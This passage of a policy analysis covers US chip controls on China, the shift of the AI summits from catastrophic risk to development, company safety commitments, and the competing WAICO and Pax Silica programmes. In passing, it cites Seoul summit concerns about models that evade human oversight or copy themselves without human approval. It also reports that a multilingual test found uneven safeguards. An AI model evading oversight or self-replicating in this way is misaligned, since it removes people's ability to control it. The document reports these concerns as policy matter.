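Amodei's positions are consistent. If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese companies might overtake them and put them under great pressure to speed up again. Restricting China's access to chips could preserve enough of an American lead to make a slowdown bearable. It would also give American negotiators something to trade, since China might accept limits on its own development in return for chips.

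If China and the United States both slowed AI development while US chip restrictions stayed in place, China would be accepting second place for as long as the agreement lasted. Its leaders might do that if they thought advanced AI threatened China itself, but they would have good reason to suspect the motives behind the offer. The restrictions also protect the market position of American companies, including Anthropic.

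The combination also depends on how well the restrictions work. If they keep China years behind, the United States can slow down for a while without an agreement. If China can get around them, as the rented chips in South-East Asia suggest, the United States will soon need China's consent, which the restrictions make harder to get. The positions are most compatible if Washington treats the chip controls as an opening bid and offers to relax them in exchange for limits it can verify. If the controls were permanent, an agreement would require China to help enforce an arrangement that keeps it at a disadvantage.

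The US government issued the November rule three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Reuters noted that Trump often takes or threatens action against Chinese technology before such meetings. That would fit the idea that the controls are bargaining material, but the pressure over smuggling explains the timing at least as well. Some cooperation may not require any trade in chips. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the two leaders needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. The same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke of "a growing need" for cooperation on AI.

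### Measures that serve both agendas

Much safety work excludes nobody, and some of it builds capacity. In 2025 Singapore's safety institute led a joint test with government teams from several countries, including Kenya, Japan and France. The teams gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Two models are too few to generalize from, but the developers got evidence of weak spots and the countries involved got practice in testing. The testers could work without a developer's permission because the weights were public, which is a safety argument for open release.

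Incident reporting can help both AI safety and cooperation if the reports reach countries outside the usual groups. G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents at Évian in June 2026, and Tanner and colleagues note that India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part in the summit's discussions. Detailed reports can also help attackers, so governments would need to agree on who can see a report before a fix exists.

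Safety and cooperation also overlap in cyber defence. The US executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The programme is American, but hospitals in many countries run the same software, and a published fix protects any of them that installs it. Paying to train hospital staff who can install fixes promptly would serve the cooperation agenda and make the safety measure work better.

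Public bodies also need to be able to judge the AI they buy. A health ministry choosing a diagnostic tool should be able to ask for test results from patients like its own and find out what happens if the supplier cuts off access. At the July 2026 dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes and more data on how AI performs in real use. In Geneva that month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for testing models. Poorer countries could gain a lot from shared tests if they also have a say in what the tests measure.

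The table below groups the main measures by their likely effects. The grouping is a judgement, and the details of a measure can change which group it belongs in. For example, a voluntary 30-day review before release has little effect on foreign users, but an open-ended review could keep a model from them indefinitely.

| Group | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serves both agendas | Testing models in local languages | Finds weak safeguards and trains local testers |
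| | Sharing incident reports widely | Gives countries without their own monitoring an early warning |
| | Sharing software fixes and helping to install them | Protects shared systems and builds technical skills |
| | Training public buyers to assess AI | Keeps out unsafe products and reduces dependence on sellers' claims |
| Serves one agenda at little or no cost to the other | Short pre-release review of frontier models | Helps safety, with a brief delay for users |
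| | Paying or inviting outsiders to report flaws in safeguards | Helps safety and excludes no users |
| | Basic digital training and internet access | Helps cooperation and adds little frontier risk |
| Trades one agenda against the other | Licences for all advanced chips sent to named countries | May reduce smuggling, but makes local computing capacity depend on Washington |
| | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | May slow dangerous uses, but costs host countries investment and may weaken free models |
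| | Barring foreigners from a frontier model | May contain a flaw for a time, but cuts off foreign users and defenders |
| | Banning open-weight releases | Prevents irreversible mistakes, but removes the models that users can run independently |
| | Publishing a highly capable model's weights without testing | Widens access, but nobody can recall the model if it proves dangerous |

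## How summit hosts changed the subject from risk to development

The AI summits began in 2023 with a focus on catastrophic risk and had mostly turned to development by 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a shift from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park to the "real-world impact of AI" in New Delhi. Some governments changed their minds over those years, and voters replaced others. The shift was also easy to make because each host largely decides what its summit is about.

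### What a host controls

The host of each summit chooses its name and decides who can attend. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit, while South Korea used only the name of its capital. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park was a closed meeting of 28 countries, the EU and invited guests. India let in 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), which describes the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

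The host's draft matters because the leaders who attend seldom rewrite it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains India's revised draft, which EU delegations received on February 10, 2026, nine days before the date on the final text. The two versions differ only in spelling, small points of grammar and the list of endorsers, which in the draft has the placeholders "A", "B" and "C". EU governments finished approving the Paris text on February 6, 2025, four days before that summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Governments evidently bargain beforehand, and the main choice left at the summit is whether to sign.

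The AI summits have no permanent secretariat to remind a new host what governments promised under the last one. The nearest substitute has been a co-chair. Britain, the previous host, co-chaired the Seoul summit with South Korea, and India, the next host, co-chaired the Paris summit with France. This may partly explain why the Seoul texts stayed close to Bletchley's and the Paris text resembled the later one from New Delhi.

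A host that wants many signatures also has a reason to soften the wording. Any government that dislikes a sentence can refuse to sign, and the easiest remedy is to delete the sentence. India cared about broad agreement, and its government pointed out that earlier summits, including the one in Paris, had failed to reach consensus, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

### The four summits' texts

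None of the summit texts is binding. The first is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Seoul summit produced a leaders' declaration, an annex on safety science and a longer ministerial statement, all of which Australia's Department of Industry published in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The AI Action Summit in Paris ended with its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and India's Ministry of External Affairs published the New Delhi declaration.

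| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks", including help with biological weapons and models that evade human oversight | No mention; the only named risk is to "information integrity" | No mention |
| Testing | Frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility", including for safety testing | "credible external evaluations" and shared testing guidelines | No testing of frontier models; technical help with audits | Shared benchmarks on a voluntary platform |
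| Access and development | Welcomes policies that "could help developing countries" build capacity | Capacity-building and joint research with developing countries | First priority: "AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" | Main subject: "affordability of and access to AI resources" |
| Follow-up | Joint study of risks, national risk policies, another meeting in 2024 | Proposals on risk thresholds before the French summit | Observatories on jobs and energy; a list of coming events | Voluntary charters and platforms, without deadlines |
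| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 57 countries on the first day's list, plus organisations | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

The Seoul ministers went furthest on safety. They named specific dangers, such as a model that copies itself without human approval, and planned to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation. They wanted proposals ready before the French summit. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, is not listed as a signatory to either Seoul document.

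The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Governments used it to praise the two earlier summits and note the "voluntary commitments launched there", then moved on to jobs, energy and digital divides. The ministers' plan for thresholds is the clearest case of a promise that was dropped when the summits changed hosts. The ministers had not assigned anyone to write the proposals, so no official had to explain their absence in Paris.

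The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". The closest passage, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Governments could interpret this wording broadly, to cover anything from protecting a model against theft to keeping a chatbot's replies polite.

The declaration is also weak on development, its main subject. The signatories "take note of" a voluntary charter on access to AI, but no government promises to supply chips, models or money. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, points out that the text avoids discussing the concentration of computing power and know-how in a few economies and companies. The Paris statement was slightly more concrete because it named nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and India, as founders of a platform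 for public-interest AI.

The large sums discussed in New Delhi were business investment. India's government expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology over two years. Nolan notes that Indian conglomerates probably account for much of that. One of them, Reliance, pledged $110 billion over seven years. Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. A data centre in Gujarat may help India a lot without benefiting Senegal, another signatory.

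It is hard to tell how much the language softened because hosts wanted more signatures. Bletchley's 28 countries included China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and all 28 accepted the word "catastrophic", so a varied group of states can agree to strong language. New Delhi's list of signatories is three times as long and includes Russia, Iran and an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety. But India also wanted a summit about development, and would probably have written a similar first draft even if it had sought only 30 signatures.

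Published counts of the New Delhi signatories differ because governments kept joining. On February 21 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, the 88 signatories cited in most early reports. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by February 24, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia is the 92nd name on the foreign ministry's list, which now has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

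HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives the number of Paris signatories as 64. That figure probably comes from counting the first 64 lines of the printed list, which include six international organisations and Estonia twice.

### Why the United States refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, and neither immediately explained why, as Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) noted that day. A British government spokesperson later said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with harder questions of national security. The United States seems to have had almost the opposite objection. In his summit speech, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and warned against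 heavy regulation.

The statement also contained several things that the new Trump administration opposed in other settings. Its title included the word "sustainable", its text mentioned gender equality, and its signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel. Washington published no list of objections, so nobody outside the government knows which of these mattered most. Britain may also have preferred not to sign a text that its closest ally had refused, whatever its own complaints.

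A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led its delegation, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." These positions are compatible because the declaration contains no global governance measures. It does not use the word "governance" or mention the United Nations, human rights, gender or climate. In it, governments promise to respect "national sovereignty", and the text repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary. Brookings concluded that the United States may be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

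The United States also had something to gain by signing. Kratsios was in New Delhi to promote American chips, cloud services and models as a base on which other countries could build what he called "sovereign AI capability", and a declaration in favour of wide adoption suited that aim. India joined Pax Silica on the sidelines of the summit, which made it a bad time to snub the host by refusing to sign.

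India therefore got the American signature that France had failed to get, but on a text that required almost nothing of the United States. Neither the Commerce Department's hold on Anthropic's models that June nor the chip rule in November broke a promise that Washington had made in New Delhi.

### What companies promised in Seoul and in New Delhi

Companies also made promises at the summits, usually more specific than the governments' own. At Bletchley Park, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to discuss testing models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among the countries. Four major developers agreed to give Britain's safety institute access to models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three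 of the four had not done so by late April 2024.

Sixteen companies made a more detailed promise in Seoul the following month. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, sets out how it was supposed to work:

1. A company assesses the severe risks of a frontier model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
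2. It sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and monitors how close its models are.
3. It decides in advance which safeguards it will add as a model approaches a threshold.
4. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these steps by the time of the Paris summit. The fourth step is the strongest promise in the series, because a company that kept it might have to abandon a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the companies set their own thresholds and judged their own models, and they could change their approach if they published their reasons.

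Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. In February 2025, just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had missed at least part of the promise. The record then improved, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, counts twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

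The remaining eight fell short. According to the late-2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six companies had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. All but Inflection are known for open-weight models, for which assessment before release matters most.

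A published framework is also only a plan. Checking whether a company followed it would require access to internal test results, and the Seoul commitments gave no outside body a right to see them. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law have since made part of the Seoul promise a legal duty. The California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Companies under these laws must still keep that part of the promise, even though summit hosts have shifted their attention to development.

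Participants in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to strengthen testing in languages and cultural settings that existing tests cover badly. Neither commitment includes a risk threshold or describes circumstances in which a company would hold back a model. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with four Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

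Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was less pleased. He said people in the corridors had discussed concerns from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but none of this reached the official outcome.

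The language commitment could still improve safety somewhat, given the uneven safeguards that Singapore's joint test found. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the commitment "a massive step forward" but worry that companies will treat it as a formality. They write that many existing tests are translated from English, and that a translated health test may omit the questions about tuberculosis that Indian patients would ask. They want local experts to help design the tests, independent evaluators to run them and companies to publish the results. The New Delhi commitment guarantees none of that, and a company could meet it by measuring only how well its model answers homework questions in Hindi.

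### Was safety abandoned, or did the series become representative?

The declarations give critics a strong case that the summits gave up on safety. Governments warned of catastrophe in 2023, planned thresholds in 2024, dropped them in 2025 and signed a text without the word "risk" in 2026. The companies' promises also moved away from safety. Over the same period the models became far more capable, so the risks had not gone away.

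The other reading is that a small meeting with narrow concerns grew to include much of the world, and safety remained one theme among several. The lists of signatories partly support this. Three African countries signed at Bletchley Park, seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi, although Nigeria and South Africa signed in Paris but not in New Delhi. The New Delhi summit was also the first in the series held in the Global South. Brookings found plenty of safety work on the sidelines of the meeting. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, presented its new edition there, and several organisations ran sessions on testing.

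This second reading describes the event quite well, but it doesn't fit the declaration. "Trustworthiness of AI systems" is one of the declaration's seven themes, but the theme barely survives because the passage on it has none of the original content about severe misuse or loss of control.

The Seoul ministerial statement is the best evidence that the summits could cover both risk and development. It has separate sections on safety, innovation and inclusivity. The safety section covers weapons and loss of human control, and the inclusivity section covers capacity-building and the AI divide. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all agreed to the statement, so developing countries did not demand the removal of catastrophic risk as a condition of attending. The differences between Seoul and Paris were the host and the American president, who took office three weeks before the Paris summit.

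The governments stopped using the summits to make promises about safety testing, but several of them continued the testing in smaller groups. Countries outside those groups lost more from the change than Britain or Japan did, because the summits had been their best chance to take part in talks about the most dangerous models.

### What Switzerland has settled for Geneva

The fifth summit will take place on June 21 and 22, 2027, at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, using AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and fostering "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second brings back the word "safe", which was missing from the New Delhi declaration. But safe use is narrower than safe development, because a developer could lose control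 of a model, or have it stolen, before any customer has used it. A Swiss news agency's account of the same decision, La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), mentions development as well as use, so the organisers may not intend the narrower meaning.

The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle-physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as the summit's delegate. She will help shape its focus and recruit senior participants. Preparatory events will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. La Télé puts the planned cost at nearly six million francs and reports that sponsors will have no influence. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, expects the summit to succeed on a budget that Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) calls rather small. In July he had named developing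 countries' participation as a Swiss priority, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

When President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, he said it would focus on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, as BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported. The two priorities published in August include neither. The Swiss may be keeping the legal work for later, or they may have been deterred by what it took to get an American signature in New Delhi.

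The August outline also leaves open whether there will be a declaration, and refers only to "potential initiatives and outcomes". Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, argued in *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026) that the summit must produce more than a nice group photo. Swiss officials seem aware that little carries over from one summit to the next. At a workshop in May 2026, they said they wanted continuity between summits and were considering how to make the series more permanent, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026).

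Participants in that workshop suggested a public register listing each commitment with a named owner and a deadline, with reviews between summits. It would be cheap enough even for Geneva's budget. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). A register would make it harder for the Emirates to drop a Geneva promise as quietly as Paris dropped the risk thresholds.

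## What the United States and China offer other countries

While summit hosts were moving the talks towards development, the United States and China were each recruiting partners for their own development offers. China built its offer around WAICO, the treaty organisation in Shanghai, while the American offer is a looser set of programmes around Pax Silica. A government that wants AI capacity can therefore choose one supplier or try to use both. The competition gives each supplier a reason to keep safety conditions light, because a condition that only one imposes makes the other's offer more attractive.

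### From a proposal to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference, a yearly trade and policy event in Shanghai. China had been working towards something like it for two years. President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and Chinese diplomats won support at the UN for their capacity-building resolution in 2024. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents the new body as a response to the Global South's call to bridge "the digital and intelligent divide".

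Xi promoted the idea that November at a summit of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies, in South Korea. The United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting, while Xi positioned China as a champion of multilateral cooperation on AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Before the signing ceremony on July 16, 2026, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

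Twenty-nine countries signed that day, and Xi announced the organisation's creation the next morning. Eight more signed with less ceremony on July 30 and 31, bringing the total to 37. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, according to the state broadcaster CCTV, and ambassadors or other embassy staff signed for Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. One more country had joined by November, when China's foreign ministry gave the total as 38.

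China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 in a one-sentence decision with no reservations. The Russian news service Vesti reported that Russia's government formally accepted the agreement on November 18 and told the foreign ministry to notify China. The organisation is not yet fully operating. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes preparations as still under way four months after the signing.

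### What WAICO's members have agreed to

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it aims to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, an association of communications authorities in the former Soviet region, lists more practical functions in its summary, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). These are harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

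According to Xinhua's account of July 19, WAICO plans to pursue its first priority, capacity-building, through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. It is also supposed to match countries that need AI systems with countries that can supply them, and to support the UN's role in AI governance. The matching could matter a good deal to Chinese companies, since China is by far the largest AI supplier among the known members.

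The same account reassures prospective members that joining does not affect their cooperation with third parties and places no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. The first reassurance makes it easier for a government to join without breaking with Washington. The second rules out little, because members could still decide later that a constraint was necessary, but it is an odd promise for a body with a strong safety mission.

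Official Chinese accounts mention a decision-making procedure and membership rules, but they do not show who controls the organisation because they omit the voting rule, the members' financial contributions and the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. The stated principle of "sovereign equality" would fit one vote per country, but China would still have a lot of influence if it supplied most of the budget, the staff and the building. Other international organisations with one dominant donor have had this problem.

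WAICO's relationship with the UN is also unsettled. It is outside the UN system, which its members promise to strengthen. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, a point that applies equally to China and the United States.

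### Who has joined

The table groups WAICO's founding members by region. It adds the eight later signatories to TNW's regional count of the first 29, which appears to leave China out of its Asian total.

| Region | Founding members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 16 | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Brunei, Vietnam, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Africa | 13 | Ethiopia, Cameroon, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
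| Europe and the Caucasus | 4 | Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Dominica |
| Not identified | 1 | |

Nine of WAICO's members already belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a Eurasian security bloc that China and Russia lead. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a declaration on AI cooperation by the bloc's leaders that names these nine countries. India, the bloc's tenth member, is not named in it and joined Pax Silica instead of WAICO.

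Members such as Russia, Iran and Cuba are under American sanctions and could not have bought an American AI package. Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam are better tests of China's appeal because they trade heavily with the United States and had a choice. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said China had been "making inroads" in South-East Asia on capacity-building by portraying itself as a voice for countries left behind.

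None of WAICO's known members is a wealthy Western country. WAICO differs most clearly from Pax Silica in its African membership, as none of the ten partners that Pax Silica added in June 2026 is African. Latin America is divided. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica within a month of Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela signing the WAICO agreement.

Most countries have signed neither founding text. In August, at least 130 or so of the UN's 193 members were outside both, leaving aside countries covered only by the EU's signature on the Pax Silica declaration. This minimum assumes that Kazakhstan was the only state in both.

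### Pax Silica and the programmes around it

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, mainly out of concern that a hostile government could cut off an essential input or obtain a sensitive technology. The State Department coordinates it. Members endorse a declaration but don't have to join an organisation or ratify a treaty. The declaration encourages them to work together on the "strategic stacks" of the supply chain, from raw materials to finished AI.

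Pax Silica held its second summit in Washington on June 25 and 26, 2026. Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, the EU and Kazakhstan joined along with the five Latin American countries, bringing the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, and more than 12 other countries took part as affiliates. A government can therefore have a limited role in the partnership without signing the declaration.

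The United States and 34 other countries signed the summit's text on sharing AI, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Tanner and colleagues summarise it as agreement on a pro-growth approach. It is the part of the American offer closest to the cooperation agenda, but agreeing on an approach to growth doesn't entitle any signatory to a specific number of chips or a place on a training course.

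The money announced after the summit was mostly for logistics. A State Department notice of July 1 invited applications for three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The winners are supposed to build a platform that checks the credentials of shippers and the origin of goods, so that chips, AI equipment and minerals can clear customs faster. The platform will start as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities and expand to other Pax Silica economies if it works. Panama may gain revenue and better port systems, but the platform would not directly give a Panamanian university any computing power.

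Countries looking for AI itself have more to gain from the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create in July 2025. It works in roughly four steps:

1. Companies form a consortium and propose a "full-stack" package, which combines chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming.
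2. The consortium names the countries or regions it wants to sell to and explains who will build, own and run the data centres.
3. The government selects packages as priorities.
4. Selected packages become eligible for federal help, such as loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk.

This is export finance, which can help a country that is short of cash at the start. A loan guarantee may lower the interest on borrowing for a data centre, but somebody still has to pay for it. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. A buyer might well prefer to depend less on all foreign suppliers, and a package that bundles chips, models and applications from one country does not provide that.

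American officials have been undermining their own efforts to export AI. Cameron Kerry, a co-author of the Brookings briefing, wrote in the title of a July 1, 2026 article that the embargo on Anthropic's models "scorches its hopes to export American AI". The November chip rule added to the difficulty. Singapore is one of the five countries that need licences for advanced chips, even though it was among Pax Silica's first signatories, so "trusted partner" status has not guaranteed access to those chips.

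### China's offer outside the treaty

China's most specific promises came in Xi's speech in Shanghai on July 17, separately from the WAICO agreement. He pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). According to Caixin Global's machine-generated summary of its coverage (2026), China also promised to set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, and to provide 30 countries with Mazu, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

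The training pledge of 1,000 places a year is useful but quite small. Each country would get 27 places a year if they were divided among WAICO's 37 other founding members, or seven or eight if they were divided among the more than 130 developing countries in the G77. Twenty-seven well-chosen officials could make a real difference to a small country's AI regulator, but they would not give Ethiopia an AI industry. The pledge's value also depends heavily on the courses, since a week-long study tour and a two-year degree could each count as one place.

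Mazu is the easiest promise to assess, because meteorologists can check whether its warnings were right and arrived in time. It could save lives without the receiving country needing a frontier model or a large data centre. It is unclear whether local staff will learn to run and adapt the system or only receive its forecasts.

China's economic planning agency published an action plan on AI cooperation at the same conference. The plan covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and "security governance". The Chinese word translated as "security", *anquan*, also means safety, so this area could cover testing models for dangerous behaviour, protecting networks from attack or both.

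China's largest contribution is probably the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, which require no pledge. At the UN talks in July, China described these low-cost models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI. Developers in Togo could download them before their country joined WAICO, and developers in Panama can still download them.

### How the offers compare

| | United States | China |
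|---|---|---|
| Price | Mostly commercial, with federal loans or guarantees for selected packages | Many models free to download; training places for developing countries |
| Control | Supplier or Washington can suspend a hosted model | Users can keep running downloaded models; hosted services can still be cut off |
| Technical openness | Leading models mostly closed | Many strong models open-weight |
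| Who may join | Countries that Washington accepts as partners | China invites any country to join WAICO |
| Conditions | Protection of sensitive technology; export rules | No published duty to test models or exclude American suppliers |
| Money | Up to $150 million in the July 2026 notice, for a shipping platform | Pledges counted in places, centres and countries served |

Chinese models are cheaper than American ones, but the gap narrows once the cost of running them is included. A server with eight advanced chips can cost several hundred thousand dollars and needs reliable electricity. A small clinic that sends a few hundred questions a day may spend less on a commercial American service than on hosting a free Chinese model, while hosting may be cheaper for a national tax office with millions of confidential records.

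The United States has the advantage on hardware. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, so China is poorly placed to supply them in bulk to Africa or Central Asia. At the conference in Shanghai, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power. China can readily provide access to models, but it can provide computing power less readily.

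These strengths complement each other. A Kazakh university could run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips in its own building and train its engineers in both countries. The November chip rule's limits on serving Chinese companies would not prevent this, because the university would be using a downloaded model for its own work. The American export packages discourage such combinations by bundling hardware with American models and applications. How far the two countries' offers exclude each other will depend heavily on contract terms that few outsiders see.

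Neither government has shown that it has delivered much so far. A notice inviting applications and a speech about training places are both early stages of spending. It would be unwise to rank the two countries on money, because the comparison would be between announcements.

### Countries that use both

Kazakhstan is the clearest case of overlapping membership. It joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then praised China's leadership in Shanghai, offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. He also said AI governance should cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics, and was a chance to get beyond zero-sum competition.

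Kazakhstan's gains are still mostly potential. Pax Silica gives it a channel to American, European and Asian buyers for its minerals, and possibly a place in the second phase of the shipping platform. WAICO may bring it Chinese training, a role in writing standards and a regional office, which Tokayev has proposed but China has not publicly agreed to. The larger benefit may be bargaining power, because each side now has a reason to make sure Kazakhstan doesn't regret joining.

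Other countries use both offers without signing both texts. All five Latin American countries that joined Pax Silica in June belong to CELAC, the regional community with which China has promised to set up an AI application centre. The United Arab Emirates belongs to Pax Silica and to two groups on China's list, the Arab League and BRICS. If China opens these centres to every member of each group, several of America's partners will be entitled to use them.

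Thailand shows that a partner's practical needs can have little to do with the rivalry. At the Shanghai conference, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul asked that AI be used to help fight online fraud and human trafficking, and welcomed China's part in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders. Thailand also needs American chips, for which the November rule now requires licences, so its government has good reason to avoid choosing between the United States and China.

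This kind of hedging becomes harder if either side starts to require exclusivity. American officials could decide that Chinese training programmes or Chinese-built software in a data centre amount to the "undue" influence that the Pax Silica declaration opposes. WAICO's promise that members may cooperate with third parties binds only WAICO, so it does not protect Kazakhstan from such a decision by the United States.

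### Display or delivery

Sceptics can fairly call WAICO mostly symbolic. The signing ceremony and leaders' speeches took place before any budget was published, and in November the organisation was still preparing to operate. Governments that signed in July gained publicity and founding-member status while giving up very little. Many members already had close relations with China, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that WAICO changed any country's policy.

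Chinese officials and state media answer that China has moved quickly. An Economic Daily commentary of November 15 argues that AI governance cannot wait, that developing countries are badly under-represented in it and that ratification within four months proves China's commitment. Four months is fast for a new international body, but ratification mainly needed approval from a legislature that almost never refuses the leadership, so it is weak evidence of how much China will spend. A budget, a named head and the first courses run by WAICO itself would be stronger evidence.

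The related argument, that open-weight releases do more good than diplomacy, is harder to answer because anyone can use a published model immediately, and no official decides which countries qualify.

But a country needs more than a model. It also needs, for example, engineers trained to adapt the model to a language such as Amharic. Guterres praised China's open models in Shanghai, and in the same speech he called for affordable computing, wider training and mutually recognised standards. Companies may also stop publishing their best models when investors want higher profits or the government grows worried about misuse. WAICO could help if its support for open-source AI became a lasting commitment to keep publishing models. As far as the official summaries show, members have no right to demand such a commitment.

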